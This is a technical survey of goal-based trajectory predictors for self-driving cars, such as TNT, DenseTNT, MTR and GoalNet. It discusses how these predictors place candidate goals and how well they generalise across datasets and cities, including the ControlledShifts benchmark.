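Suppose the designers add a candidate goal half a metre from where the car stops. This removes the coverage error, but a network trained on few examples of cars turning into driveways might rank the new goal thirtieth. If it outputs only six paths, it leaves out the one to the driveway, and the forecast may be as wrong as before. If it ranks the goal sixth, with a probability of 2 percent, minFDE falls to half a metre, but a planner may still ignore the path.

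### Targets on the map: TNT and DenseTNT

TNT, the 2020 predictor that established the goals-first method, places possible goals for vehicles, called targets, at most a metre apart along the map's lane centrelines. This placement relies on the assumption that vehicles "never depart far away from lanes", and typically produces about 1,000 targets. A small network scores each target and estimates an offset from it, so the goal can lie beside the centreline or between two targets. TNT keeps the 50 best targets and draws one path to each. It then scores the complete paths, because a likely target may be reachable only by an unlikely path, and picks six that differ enough from one another.

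Training fixes the network's weights and the designers fix the rule for placing targets, but the targets vary with the scene. In a new city, they would come from that city's map. TNT cannot easily represent a vehicle that leaves the mapped lanes, for instance to enter a car park. Its offsets have no hard limit like the 2 metres in the example, but during training the network learns only the offset from the nearest target to the true endpoint, which is short for a car in a lane. It is therefore unlikely to produce an offset of 8 metres. In tests, offsets gave a small but useful improvement, reducing the final error of the best of 50 targets from 0.69 metres to 0.53.

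*TNT* also reports errors after each stage, which lets readers estimate how many misses come from selection. On the validation scenes of the first Argoverse dataset, where forecasts run for three seconds, none of the 50 targets came within two metres of the true endpoint in 2.7 percent of cases. With the final six paths, the miss rate was 9.3 percent. The six come from the 50, so TNT discarded a good path in at least 6.6 percent of cases, or about 70 percent of its misses. Some of this loss is unavoidable, since six paths cannot cover as much ground as 50. The remaining 2.7 percent includes both cases where no candidate was close enough and cases where TNT discarded a good target when it cut 1,000 candidates to 50.

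These results suggest that ranking was the bigger problem in ordinary traffic. They are weak evidence about unfamiliar scenes, because the training and validation scenes come from the same dataset, and drivers who leave the lanes altogether are probably rare in both.

For pedestrians, TNT places a grid of targets around the person instead of taking targets from the lanes, because grid targets worked much better than map targets on the researchers' own pedestrian data. The grid includes goals for crossing mid-block, which Uber's software lacked in 2018. However, TNT uses the grid only for road users that the perception system has labelled as pedestrians.

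Gu, Sun and Zhao argued in *DenseTNT* (2021) that points on a centreline are too sparse, because each target yields only one goal and a centreline target carries no information about positions nearer the edge of the lane. Their predictor spreads candidates a metre apart across the road surface, on lanes within 50 metres of the vehicle. The candidates fill the space between lane boundaries if the map includes them, and otherwise extend 3 metres to each side of the centreline.

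DenseTNT first scores whole lanes and discards the candidate endpoints on unlikely ones. It then gives each remaining candidate a probability, producing a heatmap, and another network chooses six goals jointly from the heatmap. This network is hard to train because each recording contains only one of the possible futures. Its training labels therefore come from a search that repeatedly makes small changes to a set of goals, looking for the set with the lowest expected error under the heatmap.

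DenseTNT missed in 12.5 percent of cases with candidates 3 metres apart and in 7.0 percent with candidates 1 metre apart. Half-metre spacing brought no further gain. Closer spacing doesn't extend the area the candidates cover. In the driveway example, with candidates extending 3 metres from the centreline, the nearest one would still be 5 metres from the car. The version of DenseTNT meant for real-time use can output any coordinates, so it could in principle place a goal further out, but it is trained on heatmaps that stop at the edge of the road.

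When a car turns left from a straight-on lane, DenseTNT does have candidates on the side street, because the street is on the map and close by. But if the lane scorer relies on the lane the car is in, it may discard the whole street before the model scores any goals there. The later steps then have no candidates on that street, so a ranking error in the first step causes a coverage error in the later ones.

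Which six goals the predictor chooses also depends on what its designers want to minimise. When Gu and colleagues ran the search to minimise final error, the error was 1.05 metres and the miss rate was 9.8 percent. When they minimised misses instead, the error rose to 1.27 metres and the miss rate fell to 7.0 percent. Knoche and colleagues describe the same conflict between concentrating predicted paths on the most likely future and spreading them out. The setting that spreads them out is probably better for unexpected behaviour, though it was chosen because the benchmark officially ranked methods by miss rate.

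DenseTNT won Waymo's 2021 prediction challenge, but scoring a dense set of candidates is now mostly out of use. The use of lanes to suggest goals has lasted longer. *Fine-Grained Behavior and Lane Constraints Guided Trajectory Prediction Method* (2025) still guides its forecasts with lane constraints, combined with an estimate of the driver's intention. It also warns that the accuracy of methods like TNT depends largely on the quality of the target, since an unreasonable target can produce a path that violates the lane constraints.

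### Points learned from past endpoints: MTR

In 2022, Shi, Jiang and colleagues argued in *Motion Transformer with Global Intention Localization and Local Movement Refinement* that using fewer dense candidates reduces accuracy, while using more requires much more computation and memory. Their predictor, MTR, starts from only 64 "intention points" for each type of road user. The researchers took the endpoints of recorded paths in the training data, measured from each road user's own position and heading, and grouped them with k-means clustering, which divides points into clusters and returns the centre of each. These centres became the intention points. Several of the vehicle points lie one behind another straight ahead, representing the same direction at different speeds.

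Training fixes the 64 points, and MTR uses the same ones in every scene, regardless of the road layout. The network turns each point into a query and predicts a path for it, then gathers the 128 pieces of map closest to that path and uses them to improve the prediction. It repeats this through six layers, each time searching around the latest predicted endpoint, while the original 64 points stay the same. MTR then selects six of the 64 final paths, using a distance threshold of 2.5 metres between endpoints to remove near-duplicates.

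The driveway that a centreline predictor misses is not especially difficult for MTR, which can have a point 25 metres ahead and 8 metres to the left in every scene, whether a side street, a driveway or a hedge is there. Refinement can also move a path far from its starting point, so MTR doesn't have the hard coverage limit in the example. It is weaker on movements that were rare in training, such as a vehicle reversing quickly out of a junction. K-means puts its centres where endpoints are plentiful, so a few unusual examples hardly move them. Each training example trains only the query whose point is closest to the true endpoint, so the queries nearest to rare movements are trained on few examples. The probabilities also come from the training data, so even an accurate path for a rare movement is likely to rank low.

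In an appendix test, Shi and colleagues replaced the clustered points with an even 8-by-8 grid. The final error rose from 1.37 metres to 1.56, and the miss rate rose from 16.7 percent to 19.7. A grid places some of its 64 points where few road users go, which is wasteful in ordinary traffic but might help when someone does go there. The results are averages over ordinary scenes only, so they can't show whether it does.

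Intention points remain in use. MTR v3, which won Waymo's 2024 challenge, still starts every forecast from the static set, though it learns to shift the points step by step to suit the scene, according to *Dynamic Intent Queries for Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Prediction* (Demmler, Hartung and colleagues, 2025).

*ControlMTR* (2024), another successor to MTR, returns to using the map to place its intention points. It searches outward from the road user's current position along the centrelines that traffic rules permit, and spaces the points evenly along them. This keeps points from falling off the road, and the average results are slightly better than MTR's. But the search only places points on legal routes. For the car turning left from a straight-on lane, it would place no point on the side street, and the refinement layers would have to predict the turn without one.

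### Stored motions: MemoNet and Recall to Predict

A predictor can also store examples from its training data and look up the ones that resemble the current scene. *Remember Intentions* (2022) describes MemoNet, which stores each example across two linked memory banks. One bank holds a numerical summary of the road user's past movement and the influence of nearby road users. The other holds the road user's intention, which is a summary of where they went. MemoNet compares the current past movement with the stored ones, retrieves the intentions linked to the closest matches, and decodes them into rough endpoints. It then clusters the intentions to get a varied set. MemoNet also filters redundant entries out of the banks to save storage.

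MemoNet's memory banks stay fixed after training, but the memories it selects change with the scene. If a driver's past movement resembles nothing in the bank, MemoNet still returns the closest examples. A more likely failure occurs when a driver's past movement looks ordinary but their next move is unusual. For example, a driver about to turn left from a straight-on lane slows down first, but most stored drivers who slowed that way may have been approaching a queue. The bank may contain many left turns, but MemoNet doesn't retrieve them because they are paired with different past movements. This ranking error would occur even with a very large bank.

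Researchers still use this idea. *Recall to Predict* (Vivekanandan, Abouelazm and Zöllner, May 2026) presents a predictor with a frozen bank of 4,096 complete trajectories taken from training data. Six queries gather information about the road user's recent movement and nearby traffic, and each retrieves one stored trajectory. A decoder then adjusts the six trajectories to fit the lanes and traffic lights. An engineer can inspect which motions the network retrieved before it adjusted them, which is difficult with most other predictors.

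The bank stores shapes of movement rather than places, so the network can use the shape of a turn into a narrow street to predict a turn into an unmapped driveway. The main version doesn't use the map for retrieval, although the lanes can still shift a retrieved trajectory back towards the road during refinement. In a test on Argoverse 2, adding the map to retrieval raised the final error from 1.25 metres to 1.36.

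Movements that are missing from the bank are harder to predict. Few banks would contain the motion of the towed pickup in Phoenix, which travelled backwards and at an angle. Vivekanandan and colleagues acknowledge that their bank covers pedestrians and cyclists only coarsely because most of its trajectories come from vehicles.

Retrieval appears to depend more on a road user's own track than the queries' attention shares suggest. On average, about 42 percent of the queries' attention went to neighbouring road users and less than 8 percent to the road user's own track, with most of the rest going to a "null" option that lets a query ignore its surroundings. But letting the queries use the road user's own track reduced the final error from 1.35 metres to 1.26, and adding the neighbours reduced it only to 1.25. This eases the concern that someone behaving oddly in normal traffic would get normal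 candidates, as they would if retrieval depended little on their own movement.

This predictor appears to be worse at ranking possible paths than at generating them. On Waymo's validation data, the best path from one version had a final error of 1.11 metres, compared with 1.23 for MTR. But its mean average precision, which takes confidence into account, was 0.29, compared with MTR's 0.42. The researchers attribute this gap mainly to poorly calibrated confidence scores.

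### Why designers keep fixed sets

Despite these weaknesses, designers keep fixing candidates in advance, mainly because a network without them tends to predict the same future several times. If a network produces all its paths from one summary of the road user, the most common movements dominate training, and the paths come to resemble them. Separate targets give each path its own part of the road. Stored motions alone don't guarantee this variety, because several queries can retrieve nearly identical trajectories. *Recall to Predict* therefore adds a training penalty when its queries become too similar.

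Fixed intention points also make training more stable, because each query always handles the same region. Without them, training usually corrects whichever predicted path came closest to the true one. Shi and colleagues note that the closest path can switch at random from one example to the next, so no query learns a consistent role.

In a basic version of MTR, intention points gave a miss rate of 18.5 percent and a mean average precision of 0.31, compared with 21.3 percent and 0.26 for queries with no assigned location. The comparison somewhat favors the intention points, because there were 64 of them and only six queries with no assigned location. But when the researchers increased the number of queries under both training methods, assignment by fixed points still did much better on both measures.

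The advantage of fixed destinations disappears on some measures. A version of MTR with six queries and no fixed assignment had a lower final error than the standard version (1.04 metres against 1.23), but also a lower mean average precision (0.32 against 0.42). Free queries can move anywhere, so their predictions end closer to the true endpoint. Fixed points help the network estimate which of its predicted paths is most likely, which is probably more useful to a planner than a 19-centimetre reduction in final error.

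Map-based candidates also keep most forecasts on the road. If a predictor often forecast that cars would swerve across the pavement, the self-driving car would brake for dangers that never arrived, as the Zoox and Cruise cars did. Many of MTR's own points, by contrast, fall where there is no road, so the network has to learn from the map to pull the paths back.

### Drivers who leave the map

Demmler and colleagues ran the most direct test of fixed points on unusual behaviour, comparing them with points derived from the map. They matched each vehicle to a lane, traced every route it could legally take within eight seconds, allowing for speeds up to 15 mph over the limit, and reduced these routes to 64 points. A mixed version clustered both sets together, with three times as much weight on the map-derived points. Vehicles more than 5 metres from any lane kept the fixed points. The researchers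 trained an MTR network on the Waymo data with each set.

On average, the map-derived points helped slightly with long forecasts. The final error for vehicles at eight seconds was 2.63 metres with fixed points, 2.57 with map-derived points and 2.55 with the mixture. At three seconds, the fixed points had a lower error than the map-derived ones, 0.61 metres against 0.66. The researchers suggest that a short forecast depends mostly on a car's current speed and direction, so knowing the road layout adds little.

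They then sorted about 122,000 vehicle forecasts by how far the true endpoint lay from the nearest legal route. Up to 1 metre away, the map-derived and mixed points beat the fixed ones by about 20 centimetres. Between 1 and 1.5 metres, the advantage of the purely map-derived points shrank, and further out they did increasingly worse than the fixed points. The mixed points stayed ahead until about 3 metres, beyond which the fixed points were best. In individual scenes, the network with only map-derived points failed to predict three manoeuvres that the other two networks predicted: a car entering an unmarked car park, an illegal U-turn, and a driver cutting across several lanes into oncoming traffic.

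Demmler and colleagues call their map-derived goal points "dynamic" because the software computes them anew for each scene. In this test, these points made forecasts worse for the drivers who were hardest to predict, because the software computed them from the lanes those drivers were ignoring. Points placed without regard to the road were more useful for those drivers, so what a predictor bases its goals on evidently matters more than how often it updates them.

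Distance from a legal route is only a rough measure of illegal driving, because a car that runs a red light ends up on a legal route, while a car parked at the kerb can be 2 metres from one. The behaviours tested were also rare rather than unseen, since the training data presumably contained car parks and U-turns too. Mean average precision for pedestrians rose by 7 percent with the map-derived vehicle points and by 10 percent with the mixture, even though the pedestrians' own intention points stayed the same. The researchers attribute this to training one network on all types of road user, so some of the differences for vehicles may also have causes other than the goals.

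A benchmark called ControlledShifts withholds whole kinds of scene from MTR's training, but researchers appear not to have published a test that removes a manoeuvre from a memory bank and checks whether the predictor can still forecast it. Vivekanandan and colleagues evaluated their memory bank on the standard splits of Argoverse 2 and Waymo. Their test of smaller banks comes closest. Cutting the bank to 11 percent of its size raised the final error only from 1.27 metres to 1.30, but mean average precision fell from 0.29 to 0.20. Refinement seems to make up for most missing examples, but the predictor gets worse at picking the right path. The researchers conclude that a dense bank is essential for rare behaviour, but their results don't clearly support this, because a bank half the size, organised into fewer and larger clusters, did better than the full one. Thinning a bank also leaves some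 examples of most manoeuvres, so it is a much milder test than removing a manoeuvre entirely.

Demmler and colleagues propose leaving illegal manoeuvres to a separate module so that the main predictor can specialise in legal driving. The main predictor would score well on average, since large departures from legal routes are very uncommon in the Waymo data. But to switch modules in time, the car would have to recognise that a driver is about to break the rules, which is most of the difficulty in predicting a left turn from a straight-on lane.

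## Taking a predictor to a new city or dataset

Demmler and colleagues trained and tested their networks on the same dataset, so the test scenes shared cities, sensors and mapping software with the training scenes. A robotaxi company expanding to another city needs to know how much less accurate its forecasts will be there. Researchers usually estimate this by training a predictor on one public dataset and testing it on another.

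Yue Yao, a researcher at the car-parts supplier Continental and the Free University of Berlin, led a series of such studies. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving via Polynomial Representations*, Yao, Yan and colleagues (2024) trained three predictors on Argoverse 2 and tested them on Waymo's data. In *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025) trained on Waymo's data and tested on Argoverse 2. Yao combined the two studies in a doctoral thesis, *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026), and reran some of the models.

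### Making two datasets comparable

A predictor built for Argoverse 2 can't run on Waymo's data without changes, because it needs five seconds of observed motion and Waymo's standard task provides only 1.1. Yao and colleagues therefore gave every predictor five seconds of history on both datasets. Waymo's recordings last 9.1 seconds, which left 4.1 seconds to forecast, so they scored all predictors on that shorter period.

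They also kept only lane centrelines and pedestrian crossings in the maps, the features both datasets share. In each scene, they forecast one road user. For Argoverse 2, they used the official target. For Waymo, they used the first road user in an unordered list, other than the ego vehicle, who stayed visible throughout. This produced 199,908 training scenes from Argoverse 2 and 472,235 from Waymo.

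Removing map details did little harm. One of the predictors, QCNet, had nearly the same error on Argoverse 2 after retraining without lane boundaries and junction labels, and another, Forecast-MAE, never used them. This is consistent with *Beyond Features* (Demmler, Häringer and colleagues, 2025), in which extra map and road-user features brought no measurable improvement on the team's own recordings from Germany and the US.

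The longer history had a bigger side effect. Waymo's engineers had deliberately favoured road users who turn or change speed during the official forecast, which starts 1.1 seconds into the recording. When the forecast starts at five seconds instead, some of those manoeuvres are already over. Yao checked this by comparing where each target went with where it would have gone at constant velocity:

$$\mathbf{d} = \frac{R\,\big(\mathbf{p}_{t_0+4.1} - \mathbf{p}_{t_0}\big)}{4.1\,\lvert \mathbf{v}_{t_0} \rvert}.$$

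Here $\mathbf{p}$ is position, $\mathbf{v}_{t_0}$ is the velocity when the forecast starts, and $R$ rotates the scene so that the target faces along the first axis. A car that keeps a constant velocity scores $(1, 0)$, and one that travels straight but covers half that distance scores $(0.5, 0)$. The scores were closer to $(1, 0)$ with the later start, so the adapted Waymo task is easier than the official one.

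### Curves instead of points

Most predictors read a track or a lane as a list of points. Yao and colleagues built one called EP, for "Everything Polynomial", that reads and writes smooth curves. Each curve is a Bernstein polynomial, defined by a few control points $\mathbf{w}_n$:

$$\mathbf{p}(\tau) = \sum_{n=0}^{N} \binom{N}{n}\, \tau^n (1-\tau)^{N-n}\, \mathbf{w}_n, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1.$$

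The curve starts at the first control point and ends at the last, and the points in between bend it to either side. EP uses degree $N = 5$ for a road user's history, so six control points, or 12 numbers, replace 50 recorded positions. It uses degree 3 for lanes and crossings.

Such curves lose very little accuracy. In the thesis, sixth-degree curves followed eight-second vehicle tracks from Waymo's data with average errors of 3.7 centimetres along the direction of travel and 1.6 centimetres across it, many times smaller than the errors of good predictors.

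Most of the detail that the curves lose would mislead a network on another dataset. A low-degree polynomial can't reproduce the jitter of a noisy tracker, so the network is less likely to learn one dataset's jitter as if it were driving behaviour. Curves also reduce the differences between map formats. Argoverse 2 stores a straight lane as two endpoints, while Waymo stores many points along it. A network that reads raw points has to cope with this change, but the curve fitted to a straight lane is much the same for both datasets. Some differences remain because Waymo's lane segments are longer and more curved.

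EP predicts a road user's position, velocity and acceleration three and six seconds ahead, then solves for the sixth-degree curve that fits these and the current tracked position. Every predicted path is therefore smooth and starts at the road user's current position. EP has about 0.3 million weights, compared with 1.9 million for Forecast-MAE and 7.6 million for QCNet. It takes about 6 milliseconds per scene on a modest graphics processor, while QCNet takes 121.

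The predictors also differ in what they learn from the other road users in a scene. Forecast-MAE represents the scene from the target's point of view, predicts six paths for the target and one for each other road user, and gives the target's errors more weight in training. QCNet represents the scene from each road user's own position, predicts six paths for each, and weights their errors equally. Yao and colleagues built two versions of EP, EP-F modeled on Forecast-MAE and EP-Q modeled on QCNet. They also trained versions of every model on the target alone.

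### From Argoverse 2 to Waymo

The table gives final errors in metres after 4.1 seconds for predictors trained on Argoverse 2. "Best of six" is the smallest final error among six predicted paths (minFDE), and "top path" is the final error of the most probable path.

| Predictor | Best of six, Argoverse 2 | Best of six, Waymo | Top path, Argoverse 2 | Top path, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 0.70 | 1.02 | 2.30 | 3.37 |
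| Forecast-MAE | 0.79 | 1.54 | 2.46 | 4.34 |
| EP-F | 0.87 | 1.38 | 2.56 | 3.45 |
| EP-Q | 0.92 | 1.15 | 2.83 | 2.94 |

On familiar data, QCNet was the best of the four predictors, Forecast-MAE was a close second, and EP-Q was the worst. On Waymo's data, EP-Q's top path was the best of the four, and Forecast-MAE came last. QCNet was still a reasonable choice there, but the order of the other three reversed on both measures.

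Yao's conclusion that EP-Q performed best of all the models in this test holds only for the top path. With six paths, QCNet had the lowest error on Waymo's data, by 13 centimetres at the end of the forecast and about 1 centimetre on average. EP-Q's error rose less than QCNet's, but from a higher starting point.

A smaller network might generalise better simply because it has less capacity to memorise its training data. Yao and colleagues tested this by shrinking QCNet to 413,000 weights and Forecast-MAE to 313,000, roughly EP's size. EP's errors still rose less than theirs, and it now beat QCNet on the six-path measures too. So the curves appear to help independently of network size. The versions trained on the target alone also support this, since the top path's final error rose 36 percent for EP, 57 percent for Forecast-MAE and 72 percent for QCNet.

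Training on every road user in the scene also helped, if the network treated them all alike. It cut the rise in QCNet's error from 72 percent to 46 percent. Forecast-MAE's more selective approach slightly reduced its average path error on both the training dataset and the new one, but did not narrow the gap between them. EP showed the same pattern, with a rise of 35 percent for EP-F and 4 percent for EP-Q. A plausible reason is that a dataset's official targets are unusual, picked by rules that differ between datasets, while the other cars are closer to ordinary traffic.

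More varied training data doesn't always help, though. When Yao and colleagues added mirror images of the training scenes, EP-F's top-path error fell from 2.56 to 2.50 metres on Argoverse 2, the dataset it was trained on, but rose from 3.45 to 3.53 metres on Waymo. Both changes are too small to be strong evidence, but a developer who tested only on Argoverse 2 would have kept the mirroring.

### From Waymo to Argoverse 2

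Waymo's training set is more than twice the size of Argoverse 2's, so Yao and colleagues expected predictors trained on it to travel better. These are the final errors from the thesis for the same four models, trained on Waymo's data:

| Predictor | Best of six, Waymo | Best of six, Argoverse 2 | Top path, Waymo | Top path, Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 0.70 | 1.21 | 2.18 | 4.21 |
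| Forecast-MAE | 0.83 | 1.37 | 2.32 | 4.07 |
| EP-F | 0.82 | 1.33 | 2.16 | 3.72 |
| EP-Q | 0.80 | 1.20 | 2.16 | 3.61 |

EP-Q had the lowest errors on the unfamiliar data, this time on every measure, but all four models did much worse than on familiar data. When EP-Q went from Waymo to Argoverse 2, its top path's average error over the whole forecast rose by 78 percent, whereas it had fallen by 2 percent in the opposite direction. Yao and colleagues call the result surprising.

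Yao offers three possible explanations. First, the adapted Waymo task is easier, so it may give models too little training on difficult manoeuvres. Second, Waymo's tracks are cleaner, and a network trained on clean tracks may perform poorly on noisy ones. By one estimate, the error in the measured distance of a vehicle 20 metres away is 2.7 centimetres in Waymo's data and 6.2 centimetres in Argoverse 2's. Third, all the models used training settings that their designers had tuned for Argoverse 2. The thesis leaves the question open, since nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time.

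Part of the surprise comes from the way the studies measure robustness. They compare a model's error on one set of test scenes with its error on another, and if the second set is harder, the error rises even for a model that transfers perfectly. Comparing two copies of a model on the same test scenes, one trained on local data and one on foreign data, avoids this. The table shows how much higher the best-of-six final error was for the copy with foreign training:

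| Predictor | Tested on Waymo | Tested on Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| QCNet | +45% | +73% |
| Forecast-MAE | +85% | +73% |
| EP-F | +68% | +54% |
| EP-Q | +43% | +30% |

By this measure, all of the four models except QCNet lost less accuracy moving from Waymo to Argoverse 2 than moving the other way. The pattern is the same for the top path. EP-Q's near-perfect transfer to Waymo also looks less impressive. Its top path ended 2.94 metres off there, hardly worse than on Argoverse 2, but the top path of a copy trained on Waymo's data ended only 2.16 metres off on the same scenes.

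This comparison is also flawed, because the model trained on Waymo's own scenes had far more training data than the one trained on the other dataset. It can't show that the larger dataset transfers better, but it does suggest that harder test scenes explain much of the poor performance on Argoverse 2. Even so, more training data didn't make up for the change of dataset, since every model trained on Waymo's 472,235 scenes did worse on Argoverse 2 than the same model trained on Argoverse 2's own 199,908.

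Training QCNet on Waymo's dense maps ran out of memory even with 192 gigabytes, so Yao and colleagues limited it to the 80 nearest map elements in each scene. They suspected that this limit was why learning from all road users no longer made QCNet more robust. For the thesis, Yao raised the limit to 150 elements, the same as for EP, but the benefit didn't return, so the limit is probably not the main cause.

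None of these experiments changed just the way a predictor forms its goals, so they test dynamic goal estimation only indirectly. QCNet generates candidate paths from each scene, then uses them as anchors for a second pass that refines them. Its best-of-six error still rose by 45 percent in the transfer to Waymo and by 73 percent in the reverse transfer. EP also computes its endpoints from the scene instead of choosing them from a fixed list. All three versions of EP do this in a similar way, but their top-path error on Waymo's data rose by 4 to 36 percent, depending on what they had learned from other road users. Generating goals from the scene evidently doesn't make a predictor robust by itself, because the network that generates them has also learned from one dataset.

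### Goal paths from the local map

An older paper, *Map-Adaptive Goal-Based Trajectory Prediction* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2020), tested goals more directly. Its predictor, GoalNet, builds its goals from the map while the car is driving. The researchers worked at Uber's self-driving division, whose software had assigned lane goals by object class in the 2018 Tempe crash.

GoalNet looks for lanes within 2 metres of a vehicle's centre and follows each one forward for 80 metres, roughly the distance a car covers in six seconds at 30 mph. It follows every branch where a lane splits, and each resulting route is a goal path. A vehicle approaching a five-way junction therefore gets more goal paths than one on an open road. With a single speed profile per route, GoalNet produced an average of 2.8 predicted paths on Uber's data, while MultiPath, one of the predictors it was compared with, always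 used 64.

GoalNet then describes movement relative to each goal path, using the distance $a$ travelled along it and the distance $c$ to one side. A driver who follows a lane at a steady speed $v$ has $a = vt$ and $c \approx 0$, whether the lane is straight or bends through a right angle. The map supplies the shape of each bend, so the network only has to learn how fast people drive along a path and how far they stray from it.

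For drivers who follow none of the goal paths, GoalNet adds a fallback that uses no goal. During training, the fallback counts as the right answer whenever a driver strays 5 metres or more from every goal path. In practice, the fallback mostly extends the vehicle's current motion. When a car in one of Uber's scenes swung out to pass another, GoalNet gave the fallback a probability of 27 percent, compared with 2 percent for a car that kept to its lane.

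Zhang and colleagues trained GoalNet and two other predictors on one American city and tested them in a second, which had more unusual road layouts. MTP learns three paths without any goals, and MultiPath adjusts anchors clustered from the training data. The figures are the average error of the most probable path over six seconds:

| Predictor | Familiar city | New city | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
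| GoalNet | 2.59 m | 2.62 m | 1.16% |
| MTP | 2.66 m | 2.89 m | 8.65% |
| MultiPath | 2.86 m | 3.30 m | 15.38% |

This is the best evidence so far that goals computed for the scene help in a new place. The data for both cities came from one company's internal dataset, so differences in sensors and annotation are much less of a concern than in Yao's studies. The performance of the predictor with anchors fixed in training also dropped the most.

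However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the goals, because GoalNet's inputs also differ from those of the other two models. GoalNet takes a strip of map along each goal path, while the others take an image of the whole scene. Zhang and colleagues removed parts of GoalNet and tested it on turning vehicles in the original city. The average error of the top path rose from 3.44 metres to 3.66 without the path-relative coordinates, and to 4.04 without a feature that projects the vehicle's current motion onto each goal path. They didn't repeat these tests in the new city, so it's unknown which part made GoalNet perform well there. The data are also private, and the new-city result is a single average for the top path.

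An average over all moving vehicles mostly reflects drivers who keep to their lanes, and a correct map helps greatly in predicting them anywhere. The experiment therefore shows that GoalNet works on new roads, but not that it can predict drivers who ignore lane rules. For example, if the map had marked the lane of the vehicle that hit the Cruise car in San Francisco for right turns only, every goal path would have turned right. The fallback would have extended the vehicle's 40 mph motion roughly straight on, which is where it went. But the fallback would also predict straight on for a driver who is about to turn left from a straight-on lane and hasn't yet moved sideways, because that driver is still moving like everyone else in the lane. It can cover the illegal turn only once the turn has begun.

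Predictors with fixed goals can also do well on unfamiliar data. *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2026) trained predictors on one dataset and tested them on another, using the error measures of UniTraj, a framework that puts several driving datasets into a common format. It describes the results of MTR, which uses 64 fixed intention points, as promising on unfamiliar data. MTR's points and MultiPath's anchors are both defined relative to the road user, so they can be used in any city, and the type of anchor can't explain why MTR did well and MultiPath did badly. MTR may have done better because it uses the map around each predicted path when refining that path.

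### Separating the road from the recording

As in the test of WIMP on the two Argoverse datasets, unfamiliar roads were only one of the differences between the datasets in Yao's studies. Yao and colleagues matched the length of history, the map elements and the number of targets, but they couldn't match the tracking noise, how the mapmakers divided lanes into segments, or each company's rules for choosing scenes. Models trained on Argoverse 2 were also trained to forecast six seconds ahead, compared with only 4.1 seconds for those trained on Waymo.

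Prediction errors on a new dataset can come from faulty recordings rather than unfamiliar roads. Yao left the first Argoverse dataset out of the transfer tests partly because its timing was unreliable. About 23 percent of its tracks deviated from the nominal sampling rate, and some nominally five-second tracks lasted more than 25 seconds. A predictor that treats the points in those tracks as a tenth of a second apart will get the speeds wrong.

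One way round this is to keep the recording and change the road. *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere* (2021) did this with scenes from the first Argoverse dataset, where predictors use two seconds of motion to forecast the next three. It tested three leading models that process the scene in different ways, including one that used attention over a graph of lanes and one whose training encouraged forecasts to stay on the road. For comparison, it also ran a simple rule-based model that follows the lane centre within the limits of how a car can steer. That model's forecasts don't depend on training data, so they help distinguish roads that no car could follow from roads that a trained network fails to handle.

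According to Yao and colleagues, adding altered scenes of this kind to the training data improved generalisation, but it required more training and did not guarantee that the alterations cover what a car will meet. The more recent *GoIRL* reports that its predictor, which infers the goals behind observed movements instead of imitating the movements, generalises better than supervised models when the drivable area changes.

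Unlike a second dataset, altered roads keep the sensors and annotation the same, but the traffic is partly invented, because nobody knows how the recorded drivers would have behaved on a road that bent differently. Re-splitting a single dataset so that whole kinds of scene are missing from training keeps the sensors and annotation the same and the traffic real, but it doesn't test how a predictor handles new sensors or a new country.

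## Holding out crowded, risky and unusual scenes: ControlledShifts

In August 2026, a team led from Carnegie Mellon University published *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that re-splits Waymo's data in this way. It divides about 45,000 scenarios three times, each time keeping a different kind of scene out of training.

Each division uses two functions. A characterisation function $c$ turns a scenario $s$ into a description $e$, such as a count or a score, and a splitting rule $f$ uses the description to decide whether the scenario is "seen" or "unseen":

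$$e = c(s), \qquad f(e) \in \{\text{seen},\ \text{unseen}\}.$$

The researchers train the predictors on 70 percent of the scenarios and measure the predictors' errors on another 15 percent of the same kind and on the 15 percent they withheld. They also use a uniform split, which assigns scenarios without regard to content, to measure how much the errors differ when there is no shift.

The first division withholds the scenes with the most background agents, which are road users who have no influence on the ego vehicle. The second scores the danger around the ego vehicle and withholds the highest-scoring scenes. The third converts each road map into a graph and summarises its shape by how heat would spread through it, then sorts the maps into ten clusters and withholds the clusters that stand out most clearly from the rest.

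Crowded scenes are seldom the risky ones. The background-agent and safety test sets share only 1 percent of their combined scenes, while two random test sets of this size would share about 8 percent. One likely reason is that the safety score is averaged over road users, so dozens of parked cars lower it.

Navarro and colleagues trained four predictors: AutoBot, with 1.5 million weights, SceneTransformer (7.6 million), Wayformer (15.1 million), and a version of MTR that they cut from about 60 million weights to 27.2 million to save computing. For comparison they trained a small network called Naive, which receives only the ego vehicle's own past track, without the map or anyone else in the scene. The table gives the change from seen to unseen scenes, averaged over all five networks, with Naive's own change beside it:

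| Withheld scenes | Final error (minFDE) | Naive's final error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (uniform split) | +0.6% | +1.2% | −0.2% |
| Many background agents | +21.1% | +12.3% | −21.9% |
| High safety relevance | +10.9% | +3.0% | +25.6% |
| Atypical road layout | +13.0% | −4.6% | −5.4% |

The collision rate is the share of scenes in which a predicted path comes within 25 centimetres of the path another road user actually took. The final error of the four methods other than Naive rose by 23.3, 12.9 and 17.4 percent under the three shifts.

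### Crowded scenes

In *Robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles*, Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues (2024) distinguish robustness tests on selected slices of real data from tests on data that researchers have altered. The background-agent test does both, because Navarro and colleagues picked the scenes with the most background agents and then deleted those agents before testing. A predictor that correctly identifies which agents matter should forecast the ego vehicle's path equally well without the others. In their appendix, Navarro and colleagues describe the test as exposing predictors to densely populated scenes, which fits the selection but not the deletion.

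The 21.1 percent rise therefore has at least two causes, which Naive's results help to separate. Naive never receives data on other road users, so deleting them can't change its forecasts, yet its final error rose by 12.3 percent. The ego vehicle's movements in these scenes must have been harder to extrapolate, or less like those in training. Collisions probably fell in large part because the deletion left fewer road users to hit.

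In an earlier study, *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) changed scenes only by deleting road users. They had five people review each scene in Waymo's validation data and mark every road user who influenced the car recording it. The researchers counted a road user as causal if at least one reviewer marked it, because they preferred keeping an irrelevant road user to deleting a relevant one. On average, only 13 percent of the road users in a scene counted as causal. The researchers then deleted all the others and forecast the recording car's path again.

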